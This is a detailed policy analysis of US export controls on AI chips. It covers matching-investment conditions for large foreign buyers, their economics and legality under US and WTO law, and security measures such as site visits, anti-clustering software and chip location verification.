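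Counting chips is the worst of the three methods because the count does not reflect how much each chip can do, so a buyer can choose the cheapest product that qualifies. Megawatts are easy to verify but need a rule about who supplies the hardware, because an empty building with a grid connection costs less than a third as much as a working data center. Dollars account for differences between chips, but BIS would have to audit prices, and a buyer with a good discount would owe less for the same compute.

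The UAE deal doesn't settle which measure to use. The White House's wording suggests megawatts or computing power, while *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, described an investment matching the dollar value of the chip shipments. For the buyer in this example, matching megawatts or computing power could mean investing from $6.3 billion to more than $20 billion, while matching the dollar value would mean investing $13.9 billion.

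### Does matching double the buyer's cost?

According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the condition would have made AI chips "twice as expensive" for foreign buyers. That is roughly right for the cash a buyer would have to raise. A company that planned to spend $22.1 billion at home would need $44.2 billion if it had to match the full cost of the site. A sovereign wealth fund can raise that much, but many cloud companies could not borrow it, so the condition might in effect deny them the chips.

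The required investment costs the buyer less than the amount invested, because the buyer owns what it builds. The cost is the return it gives up by investing in the United States instead of in its best alternative, plus compensation for any added risk. Suppose the alternative earns 10 percent a year, the American data center earns 8 percent, and the buyer wants another percentage point for having its money tied up in a foreign country. The annual shortfall is 3 percent of the $22.1 billion invested, or $663 million. Over five years, discounted at 10 percent, that is about $2.5 billion, which raises the cost of the original project by 11 percent. If the buyer only has to match the price of the racks, the increase is about 7 percent. The cost would double only if the American investment were a total loss.

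The shortfall could also be zero. IREN expects about $1.94 billion a year from Microsoft for its 200 megawatts, or $9.7 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the annual cost of a large American data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, including a normal return on capital. The comparison is rough, since Epoch's model assumes slightly older chips and a big cloud company as owner, but it suggests that a foreign investor with a good tenant needn't lose money.

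Emirati investors may earn higher returns in the United States than at home, which would give them good reason to build there even without a requirement. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates the effect of the war with Iran by assuming a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs apart from the computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5 percent of capital spending. On those assumptions, returns in the UAE probably fall below American ones.

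### Money that would have come anyway

An investment is additional if it would not have happened without the condition. Suppose the buyer in the example had already planned to spend $15 billion on American data centers. It could count those projects toward its $22.1 billion obligation and add $7.1 billion to meet the rest. If half of the new money went to sites where an American company would otherwise have built, using the same grid connection, the United States would gain about $3.5 billion of data centers, or 16 percent of the amount BIS would report.

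The buyer also loses less, because it earns a lower return only on the $7.1 billion it would have invested elsewhere. With the same 3-point shortfall, it loses about $0.8 billion instead of $2.5 billion. A condition that appears to cost the buyer little is therefore probably not changing much about where it invests.

The UAE, for example, could easily match the value of its chip imports with investment it had already pledged. The Star reported that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. At GB300 prices, that is about $35 billion of equipment a year. The UAE's earlier $1.4 trillion pledge works out at $140 billion a year, so a quarter of it would be enough.

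Some of the Emirati investment began long before the US licensed chip exports to G42. The UAE Embassy points out that Emirati investors have backed GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, for more than 15 years. When the first G42 licenses were approved, Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, called his country's investments in American data centers and other industries part of "a long-term strategy". As a diplomat, he has an interest in describing them that way, but the description fits the record.

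BIS could count only projects announced after the license application, or only investment above the buyer's average for the previous three years. Buyers would respond by delaying their announcements. A baseline would also need figures both sides accept, and the US government's estimates of Emirati investment differ widely.

How much foreign investment displaces American investment depends on what is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Outside capital is therefore more useful than when these companies could pay for everything themselves. But Bernstein, according to 财联社, expects electricity supply and government restrictions to delay some American projects. Where grid connections are the bottleneck, another investor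 mostly raises the price of a connection. A rule meant to add data centers would work better if it also required new power plants.

### Keeping leverage after the chips arrive

Chips can arrive within months if the foreign site is ready, while the matching investment takes years. Just Security says connecting a 100-megawatt American data center usually takes two years. Epoch AI found that sites reached a gigawatt between one and 3.6 years after construction began. Companies typically write off AI servers over about five years, so a buyer could have used up much of its chips' value before anyone could tell whether it had made the promised investment.

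Staged delivery limits the damage. BIS could license the 200,000 chips in four batches of 50,000 and release each new batch once the buyer had spent another quarter of the investment. A buyer that stopped paying would walk away with one unmatched batch instead of four. The Emirati licenses worked somewhat like this, since The Star's sources said that later ones would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans unfolded. (A plan is weaker evidence than money spent, however.)

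The drawback of delivering the chips in stages is delay. If each stage takes a year, the last batch arrives three years after the first, when Nvidia will be selling better chips. A buyer that has already finished its $6.3 billion site would leave three quarters of it empty in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third. At 10 percent a year, the idle capital would cost about $0.9 billion. The buyer can avoid most of that cost by building in stages too, as IREN is doing in Texas.

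Escrow allows all the chips to be exported at once. The buyer deposits money with a bank, which returns it as construction passes agreed milestones and hands it to the US government if the buyer defaults. The deposit only has to exceed what the buyer would save by defaulting, which was $2.5 billion in the example, or 11 percent of the obligation. A 20 percent deposit, or $4.4 billion, would be enough. If the American project were less attractive, with a shortfall of 6 points instead of 3, defaulting would save $5 billion and the same deposit would be too small. The buyer also loses about $265 million a year if the deposit earns 4 percent and the money could earn 10 percent elsewhere.

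Revocable approval is the cheapest option for an honest buyer, though it gives the least protection against a dishonest one. BIS can stop future shipments, but it can't easily recover chips from a building in another country. The threat of losing future shipments therefore works on a company that expects to need the next generation of chips and hardly at all on one that already has everything it wants. G42, for example, temporarily needs no license and can buy as many chips as it likes before the April 2027 deadline. Emirati officials promised to make G42 an American company, mostly owned by American investors, according to Just Security, but G42 will still have its chips if they don't.

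Any deadline also needs an exception for delays that the buyer didn't cause, such as when a town refuses a permit or a utility can't supply power. This exception is hard to police because a buyer that no longer wants to invest can choose a site where such delays are likely and wait.

For a buyer with a single project, combining stages with a deposit looks best. A government that will want chips for decades has more to lose from a refusal, so BIS could reasonably ask it for less security in advance.

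### What offsets and past pledges have yielded

Governments have long used a similar bargain, called an offset, in the arms trade. A country that buys fighter jets often requires the manufacturer to invest there, buy local goods or share technology. In an offset the buyer makes the demand and the seller pays, the reverse of an investment condition on chips, but the drafting problems are much the same. Officials have to decide what earns credit, and they often award more than a dollar of credit for each dollar spent on a favored project, so the reported total can exceed the amount spent.

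The economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne collected case studies of offsets in their 2004 book *Arms Trade and Economic Development*. They found that offset deals tended to cost more than buying the weapons outright, created little lasting employment and rarely transferred much technology. One reason for the higher cost is that sellers can add the cost of the offset to the price. A chip buyer can't raise Nvidia's price, but it can ask for something else in return, such as looser security conditions.

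Large pledges to invest in the United States have a mixed record. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion in a Wisconsin factory and create up to 13,000 jobs. In 2021 it signed a new contract with the state for $672 million and 1,454 jobs. Wisconsin had tied its tax credits to hiring and investment, so it lost far less than it had risked under the original deal. Local governments had less protection because they had already paid for land, roads and water pipes. Microsoft later bought part of the land for one of the largest AI data centers in the country.

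Foreign governments can also fall short of their commitments. China agreed in January 2020 to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought 58 percent of the total it had promised, less than if its purchases had stayed at their earlier level. The pandemic explains part of the gap, but the deal also had no penalty that the United States was willing to use.

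TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020, raised its planned investment to $165 billion by 2025, and now makes advanced chips there. It had American customers for the chips, and the government paid its subsidy in installments as the work progressed.

A handful of famous cases can't reliably show how often investors keep their promises, but they suggest that investors do so when the project makes commercial sense and payment depends on progress. This leaves anyone drafting a chip rule with a difficult choice, because the projects most likely to go ahead are also the most likely to have gone ahead without the rule.

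## Arguments and legal limits on investment conditions

The Commerce Department defended the March 2026 draft mainly by pointing to its deals in the Gulf. The reasoning behind those deals is roughly that the United States controls a good that other countries badly want, so buyers will accept terms beyond the price. If those terms include building data centers in the United States, more of the world's compute will be there, and governments with a lot of money invested in the country will have a reason to keep good relations with Washington. Critics dispute every step of this argument, and the law adds a further difficulty because it treats a payment to the government very differently from a promise to build something.

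### Can buyers turn to Huawei instead?

Bloomberg wrote that the draft would have given Washington "broad control over whether other countries can build facilities" for AI. That control is valuable only while buyers lack a good substitute for US chips. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but it had little to sell abroad when Microsoft warned in 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would drive countries to Chinese suppliers.

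Huawei has more to offer foreign customers now, though it is still at an early stage. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported in June that the company had not yet decided whether to deploy the chips there. The Straits Times reported in September, in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but that its chips still trailed Nvidia's best. According to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026), Huawei's cloud business began renting clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to customers abroad on November 30, two months after it had done so in China. The launch does not show how many foreign customers rent the chips.

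Foreign customers also have a legal reason to hesitate to use Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using them without its permission might be breaking US export rules, because it believed Huawei had developed or made the chips in violation of those rules.

Malaysia is the best test so far. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project to give the country more control over national data, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Malaysia had not announced a supplier, as Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, so Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* was premature in calling it the first known case of a foreign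 government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. In December, The Star's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reported that the government was preparing two separate systems, one involving American technology and one using Chinese technology, after Washington had pressed Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim for a role.

Malaysia considered Huawei when most Malaysian buyers could get Nvidia chips without a license or an investment condition. It said it wanted control over data. American pressure then won back part of the project, which suggests that Washington still has leverage, but not enough to keep Huawei out.

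The project is also small. If Malaysia spent the whole $494 million on Nvidia's GB300 racks at about $5 million each, it would get around 7,000 chips, less than 4 percent of the 200,000 at which the draft's investment condition would have applied. Huawei can fill an order of that size, but it is unlikely to supply 200,000 chips to one foreign buyer while it can't meet demand in China. The warning about Chinese suppliers is therefore more convincing against the draft's conditions for small and medium-sized buyers than against the investment condition. Those buyers would have needed a license and often an assurance from their government. Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, so the largest buyers may eventually have a choice of supplier too.

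### Will buyers pay, and will they wait?

Gulf governments have shown that some buyers will promise investment to get chips. Buyers without state funds as large as theirs might cancel or shrink their projects.

Sellers are cautious about objecting. Nvidia did not respond when Alper and Nellis asked for comment on the draft. A spokesperson, asked about the government's 15 percent share of its H20 sales, replied, "We follow rules the U.S. government sets," according to *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*. Nvidia depends on BIS for licenses, so its failure to object is weak evidence that it approves.

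Delay is a bigger problem, because a buyer can't arrange its financing until it knows whether officials will ask for an investment and how large it must be. Unsettled investment plans helped delay the UAE's chips in 2025. A license requirement can interrupt trade even without an investment condition. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Tanner, *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, written about a week after the new requirement took effect).

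Supporters could answer that a published formula would be more predictable than the private bargaining behind the Gulf deals. That is a good argument for a rule with a fixed ratio and a deadline, but the March draft reportedly included neither.

### Does investment make a buyer safer?

Saif Khan, the former Biden official, suspected that the draft was meant for bargaining with allies, but he told Alper and Nellis that it could also help reduce chip diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. Those benefits would come from the licenses, monitoring and inspections rather than the investment requirement, because investing in US data centers doesn't make chips abroad any harder to steal.

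The supporters' best reply is that the location of compute matters in itself. Suppose the United States has 75 of the world's 100 units of compute, and buyers add 20 units abroad. The American share falls to 62.5 percent. If the buyers also add 20 units in the United States, it falls only to about 68 percent (95 of 140). But much of that matching capacity might have been built anyway. If only 16 percent of it is new, as in the earlier example of a buyer that already had large investment plans in the United States, the share falls to 63.5 percent, one percentage point higher than without the condition.

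Critics also fear that bargaining will distort the security review. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to the 15 percent deal by arguing that decisions about chip sales should rest on the best available security analysis, and called mixing in revenue "a bad mistake". Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025) reported that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior House Democrat on China policy, objected that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

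Both were criticizing cash payments for sales to China, where the security risk is greatest. With a friendly buyer, officials can use the same leverage to get better security. The UAE accepted American security terms that included removing Huawei equipment, according to Yao Xu and Li Chenyao in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). But a buyer that faces too many demands will give up or look elsewhere, so demanding investment makes it harder to insist on inspections or access to customer records.

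How serious this trade-off would have been depends on whether the draft required the largest buyers to provide both investment and security assurances, as Yao and Li believed, or investment "or" security assurances, as Reuters reported. Under the "or" wording, a rich buyer might have avoided some of the security terms by investing.

The Commerce Department has since made a large deal without announcing an investment condition. On November 23, 2026, it agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centers that American companies run there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks. It mentions Qatar's 2025 promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion,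 including investment in the United States, only as background. That promise may well have helped Qatar get the chips, but the department evidently didn't need a formal investment rule to get security terms from a buyer of this size.

### Do ties of capital bind partners?

A government that has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centers has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. Yao and Li accept that "matching investment" would tie other countries' AI development more closely to the United States, but they see it as a way for the United States to collect rents (profits from controlling a scarce good). They also expect American inspections and disclosure demands to weaken other countries' control over their own infrastructure. Their example is Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with the computing power of 200,000 GB300 chips and would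 have had to open its European sites to American scrutiny. They predict that in the long run the world will split into an American AI camp and one that has to develop without the United States.

Scholars at a Chinese state university have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some American writers share the concern. Just Security has published an argument that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from a rules-based export system. Malaysia is also hedging with its plan for two systems.

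A partner that hedges by buying from both sides, however, still has a reason to cooperate with each. The stronger reason for doubt is that capital gives the investor influence too. If a Gulf fund owns part of the infrastructure that American AI companies use, those companies have a reason to lobby against any penalty on the fund's government, which could make it harder for BIS to punish diversion.

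Some of the resistance to the draft came from within the administration. According to Fudan University, a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect "what President Trump has said on export controls" or his policy of encouraging exports.

### Promoting exports instead

On March 16, three days after withdrawing the draft, the Commerce Department announced the next phase of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, American companies form consortia and offer packages that the US government helps them sell, with no requirements placed on the foreign buyer.

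A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer of an AI system: hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single deal and supplies only what that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting other agencies. According to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the winners may get priority in export license reviews, preferred access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

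Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the early rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies still submitted 78 applications by the summer, three times as many as the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the time that they were short of staff.

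On November 16 the department chose the first 33 packages for what is now called the American SI Exports Program, including one from the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats would present the packages to foreign customers as a "menu" and that applications for single deals would open on November 30. Being on the menu doesn't guarantee a sale, so the number of packages is weak evidence of whether the program works.

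Critics of the AI Exports Program see a problem that also affects investment conditions. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should support deals that would not happen without it, but that these are also the deals most likely to have no sustainable business case. American support could make the most difference in countries where China is a credible rival, and the governments of those countries are the keenest to deal with both sides. The paper recommends that the administration choose the countries that matter most, address their worries about sovereignty and make support conditional on customer checks and measures against smuggling. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, where Khan works, also recommends basic security requirements, as well as benchmarks for judging whether the program succeeds.

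Promotion and licensing can support each other. Priority in license review helps a seller only if its customer needs a license. The administration made public its license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries on the same day that it named the 33 packages. For a Malaysian buyer, one of these packages may now be the quickest way to get Nvidia chips. BIS could use its control over access in this way to favor American models and software without asking for investment.

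### How the law treats a payment and a pledge

Most of the legal debate concerns money the government has already sought: 15 percent of H20 revenue under the 2025 deal and a 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China. The same legal questions apply to an investment pledge, but the answers differ.

| Legal limit | Cash share of revenue | Investment pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes of the Export Control Reform Act | Raising revenue is not one of them | Arguable, as foreign policy or support for the defense industry |
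| The act's ban on license fees | Probably breaks it | Probably doesn't, unless the US government gets the money |
| Constitution's ban on export taxes | Serious problem for chips shipped from the United States, smaller for chips shipped from Taiwan | Probably not a tax |
| Court review | Possible, if the right plaintiff sues | Possible, but harder to win |
| World trade rules | May be legal as an export duty, if it treats countries alike | Probably breaks the ban on export restrictions, unless the security exception applies |

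### The purposes of the act and its ban on fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits controls only as far as necessary to further US foreign policy significantly or to stop exports that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential. Congress also listed more specific aims, such as preventing the spread of weapons, preserving American military superiority and strengthening the defense industrial base. It declared that national security requires American leadership in technology, which depends partly on companies being able to compete abroad.

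BIS could connect an investment condition to several of these aims. It could argue that American data centers serve the military, or that investment ties strengthen an alliance. Opponents could reply that Congress wanted controls to be no wider than necessary, and that refusing chips to a trustworthy Japanese company because it won't build in Ohio has little to do with security. This is a good reply, but the act's aims are broad enough that a court might well defer to BIS.

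The fee ban is much more specific. 50 U.S.C. 4815(c) bars BIS from charging any fee "in connection with" filing or reviewing a license application. Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily that the ban made the 15 percent deal legally doubtful. A BIS official noted that the licenses themselves did not mention the payment. That is a weak defense, since the ban covers fees connected with an application whether or not the license mentions them. The White House said in August 2025 that it was still working out whether the deal was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*.

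Lawyers disagree more about the 25 percent tariff. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government might have chosen a tariff to get its share without breaking the fee ban. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that this only moves collection from licensing to customs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the question debatable and finds no court decision interpreting the ban. Defenders can point out that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to any made in the United States. Dong's argument is stronger on substance, because Trump presented the 25 percent as what the country would get for allowing the sales.

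An investment pledge doesn't fit the word "fee" well, because the buyer pays a builder instead of the government and owns the result. This argument weakens as the US government gains more control over the money. Under Japan's 2025 trade deal, for instance, the US President selects the projects that Japan finances, and the United States takes 90 percent of the profits once Japan has recovered a set amount. If BIS asked for a similar pledge in return for a license, a court could reasonably consider it a fee. An escrow deposit that the government keeps when a buyer defaults carries a similar risk. BIS could reduce that risk by treating the deposit as security for the fines it can already impose on companies that break license conditions. Those fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

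### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on the goods themselves and to charges on activities closely tied to exporting, such as insuring the cargo. In 1998 it struck down a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo, which the government had defended as a user fee for harbors. A charge counts as a user fee only if it matches the cost of a service, and a percentage of Nvidia's sales has no connection to what BIS spends reviewing applications.

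The H20 deal might have avoided the clause because those chips could go directly from Taiwan to China. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the constitutional case weaker for such chips, since they are not "exported from any State", but thinks the fee ban still applies. Dong notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the point. Experts also disagreed about whether the payment was an export tax. In *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*, the trade lawyer Jeremy Iloulian said it was hard to tell without knowing more about the agreement. The economist Kyle Handley said it "sure looks like an export tax to me".

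Sending the H200s through the United States let the government charge an import tariff but made the Export Clause harder to avoid, because the chips now leave for China from American soil. According to the Congressional Research Service, they probably would not enter the country without the testing requirement. That also casts doubt on the tariff's legal basis, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The tariff exempts nearly every domestic use and seems designed to collect money on goods that are about to leave. Its defenders reply that it encourages companies to make their export chips in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some deference under Section 232.

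The Export Clause bars taxes on exports but doesn't stop Congress from regulating or banning exports, so the government can attach conditions other than taxes. A requirement to invest is probably not a tax, because it raises no money for the government. The requirement would lose that defense if it let buyers pay the Treasury instead of investing.

### Who could sue, and what a court could review

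Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff can still claim that BIS exceeded its powers, but must show that the agency violated a clear and specific prohibition. FedEx and the textile company Changji Esquel both lost such cases against the Commerce Department in a federal appeals court in 2022. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court stressed how rarely this kind of claim succeeds.

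Dong thinks a challenge to the cash payments could succeed because the fee ban is a specific prohibition of the kind earlier plaintiffs lacked. No equally clear provision forbids BIS from asking for investment. Constitutional claims are possible against both conditions, but they are also stronger against the payments than against investment pledges.

Opponents of cash payments can also cite *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The decision makes it harder to argue that a general power over trade includes a power to raise revenue. It is least useful against an investment pledge. It is also less useful against the 25 percent tariff than against cash payments, because the Court contrasted the Act with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

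A plaintiff also needs standing, which means showing that the government's action injured it in a way a court can remedy. Dong believes many companies could do this, including rival chipmakers, cloud providers that lose Chinese customers and American buyers whose orders arrive late. States might also have standing if the payments reduce Nvidia's taxable income. The Congressional Research Service is less sure, and adds that chipmakers themselves have little reason to sue because they could lose their licenses if they won.

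Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the payments. They asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement, so a victory would not directly decide whether the government may collect the money.

### World trade rules

The US Constitution lets Congress restrict exports but not tax them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, does almost the opposite. Its Article XI generally forbids governments to restrict exports through quotas, licenses or similar measures, but exempts duties, taxes and other charges. A cash share that counted as an export duty could therefore be legal. One that counted as an administrative fee could not exceed the approximate cost of the service. Either way, a charge only on sales to China would conflict with GATT Article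 I, which requires the United States to treat exports to all members alike.

An investment condition is harder to defend under GATT Article XI, partly because of a case that the United States helped win. Argentina had required companies to promise, for example, to invest locally or export more before they could import goods. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body ruled against Argentina in 2015. The case concerned imports, but the same sentence of Article XI also covers exports. Deals that give the UAE easier access to chips than Poland gets would also conflict with Article I.

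The United States would rely on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a government to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. American officials have long held that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed since a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. They check whether the circumstances exist and whether the measure has a plausible connection to the security interest. Restrictions on chips for the Chinese military would have a good chance of passing that test. An investment condition would be hard to justify this way, because paying for a data center in Texas would not obviously make a Polish company less of a security threat.

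A WTO complaint would probably not force the United States to change its rules. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did after panels rejected its security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022. China filed a complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, and the US government replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. An ally that objected to an investment condition would have more influence through its own trade talks, where it could threaten to withhold purchases or investment it had already promised.

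## Security conditions on chip exports

BIS has a stronger legal basis for security conditions than for investment conditions, because preventing diversion is one of the main purposes of the Export Control Reform Act. The practical problem is that most of the checking falls to people who profit from the sale or to governments that want the data center.

| Condition | Who checks | What it can reveal | How it fails |
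|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | The data center operator | Renters on a restricted list or with an openly Chinese parent | The renter uses a front company, or the operator looks away |
| Reporting | The exporter or buyer reports, and BIS compares | Deliveries that don't fit the site | Everyone tells the same false story |
| Physical and cyber security standards | The operator or an outside auditor | Poor locks, weak passwords, missing records | The operator is the one diverting the chips |
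| Government-to-government assurance | The buyer's government | Whatever local customs, police and company registers can find | The government lacks the staff or the will |
| Site visit | A US export control officer | Missing or fake servers on that day | The operator prepares for the visit, or moves the chips afterward |
| Location verification | Servers that exchange messages with the chip | A chip that is too far from where it should be | Someone copies the chip's key, or the chip stops answering |

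### Screening, reports and security standards

Under the January 2026 rule for H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its information about customer screening and remote users from the buyer, through the exporter. The buyer's description may differ from what the operator's sales staff do. BIS estimated that 100 more applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each, which might be enough time to fill in a form but not to audit a data center.

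Reports are more useful when BIS can compare them with something the buyer doesn't control, such as electricity. A site with a 10-megawatt grid connection can power about 55 racks of GB300s, or 4,000 chips. If exporters report sending 20,000 chips there, most of them are probably somewhere else.

The January rule requires applicants to describe their physical security but sets no minimum standard for it. The AI Diffusion Rule was stricter with approved buyers, requiring them to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for unclassified cloud services. Such standards protect chips and models from burglars, hackers and dishonest employees. They do much less to stop a data center's owner from selling the chips, because the owner controls access to the building.

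### Assurances and site visits

After a government signs an assurance, its agencies have to make sure that the goods stay with the named user and serve the stated purpose. They can search a warehouse or question a company's directors, which American officials abroad generally can't do. If the government breaks its promise, BIS can't sue it but can refuse later licenses, which also punishes honest buyers in that country.

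An assurance is also only as reliable as the information it is based on. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports. If the United States has such evidence and keeps it secret to protect its sources, the Malaysian authorities may not know which company to investigate.

US export control officers based in embassies carry out pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications. In a verification, they look for the delivered goods and compare serial numbers with the export records. Both kinds of check need the host government's consent, and in China the commerce ministry arranges the visits and attends them. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if the host government holds up a check for 60 days. Exporters then can't use license exceptions for that company. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the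 Entity List.

An officer can check for missing chips without inspecting every server. If the operator of the site with 2,778 racks and 200,000 chips has sold 5 percent of the racks, an officer who checks 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has sold only 1 percent, or about 2,000 chips, the officer has to check around 280 racks for the same chance.

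This arithmetic assumes that the officer chooses the racks and that the equipment in them is real. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* mentions a smuggling case in which the suspects allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse. An officer can guard against this by switching on a server and having the chips identify themselves, which takes longer than reading a label. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators can also prepare for "periodic" inspections, and that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits for that reason.

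### Software to keep small installations small

Visiting every small buyer would be impractical. The March 2026 draft would have waived the license for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips, provided that the exporter monitored them and they used software to prevent clustering. Alper and Nellis gave Nvidia and AMD as examples of exporters that would have had to do this monitoring. The Commerce Department did not say publicly which software it meant, and no chipmaker is known to sell such software for data centers.

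In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed something similar as a basis for exempting chips from export controls. In their design, each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips. A literal ban on connecting chips would rule out many ordinary uses. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, so it needs at least six B200s just to hold it.

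Limiting traffic in and out of the installation looks more workable. Two small sites training one model with 70 billion parameters in the ordinary way would have to exchange about 140 GB of updates after every step, which takes almost 19 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. The computation for each step may take only ten seconds, so the chips would sit idle nearly all the time. The limit would hardly affect serving customers, because 10,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second would use less than 2 percent of that connection.

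But in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that lets sites work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. If the two sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would lose 19 minutes for every 83 minutes of training. DeepMind first tried the method on small models, and it has drawbacks, but it makes a traffic limit a much weaker barrier than it would once have been.

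The buyer may also remove the software. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled the limiter on one model, and by mid-2022 outside programmers had defeated it on most of the others. A front company with 900 data center chips would have far more money at stake than a hobby miner. An exporter monitoring the chips could detect that the software had stopped reporting, but by then the chips might be in another country.

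### How location verification works

Location verification relies on a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside the chip and the owner can't read. Nvidia's recent data center chips already have such keys, which customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine. The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
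2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature identifies the chip, and the new number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign.

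An operator can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. A smuggler who keeps the chip in Shenzhen and forwards the challenge through a computer in Malaysia gains nothing, since the message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. Radio signals, and light in newer hollow fibers, exceed the 200 km figure and travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would read a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of 1,500 km.

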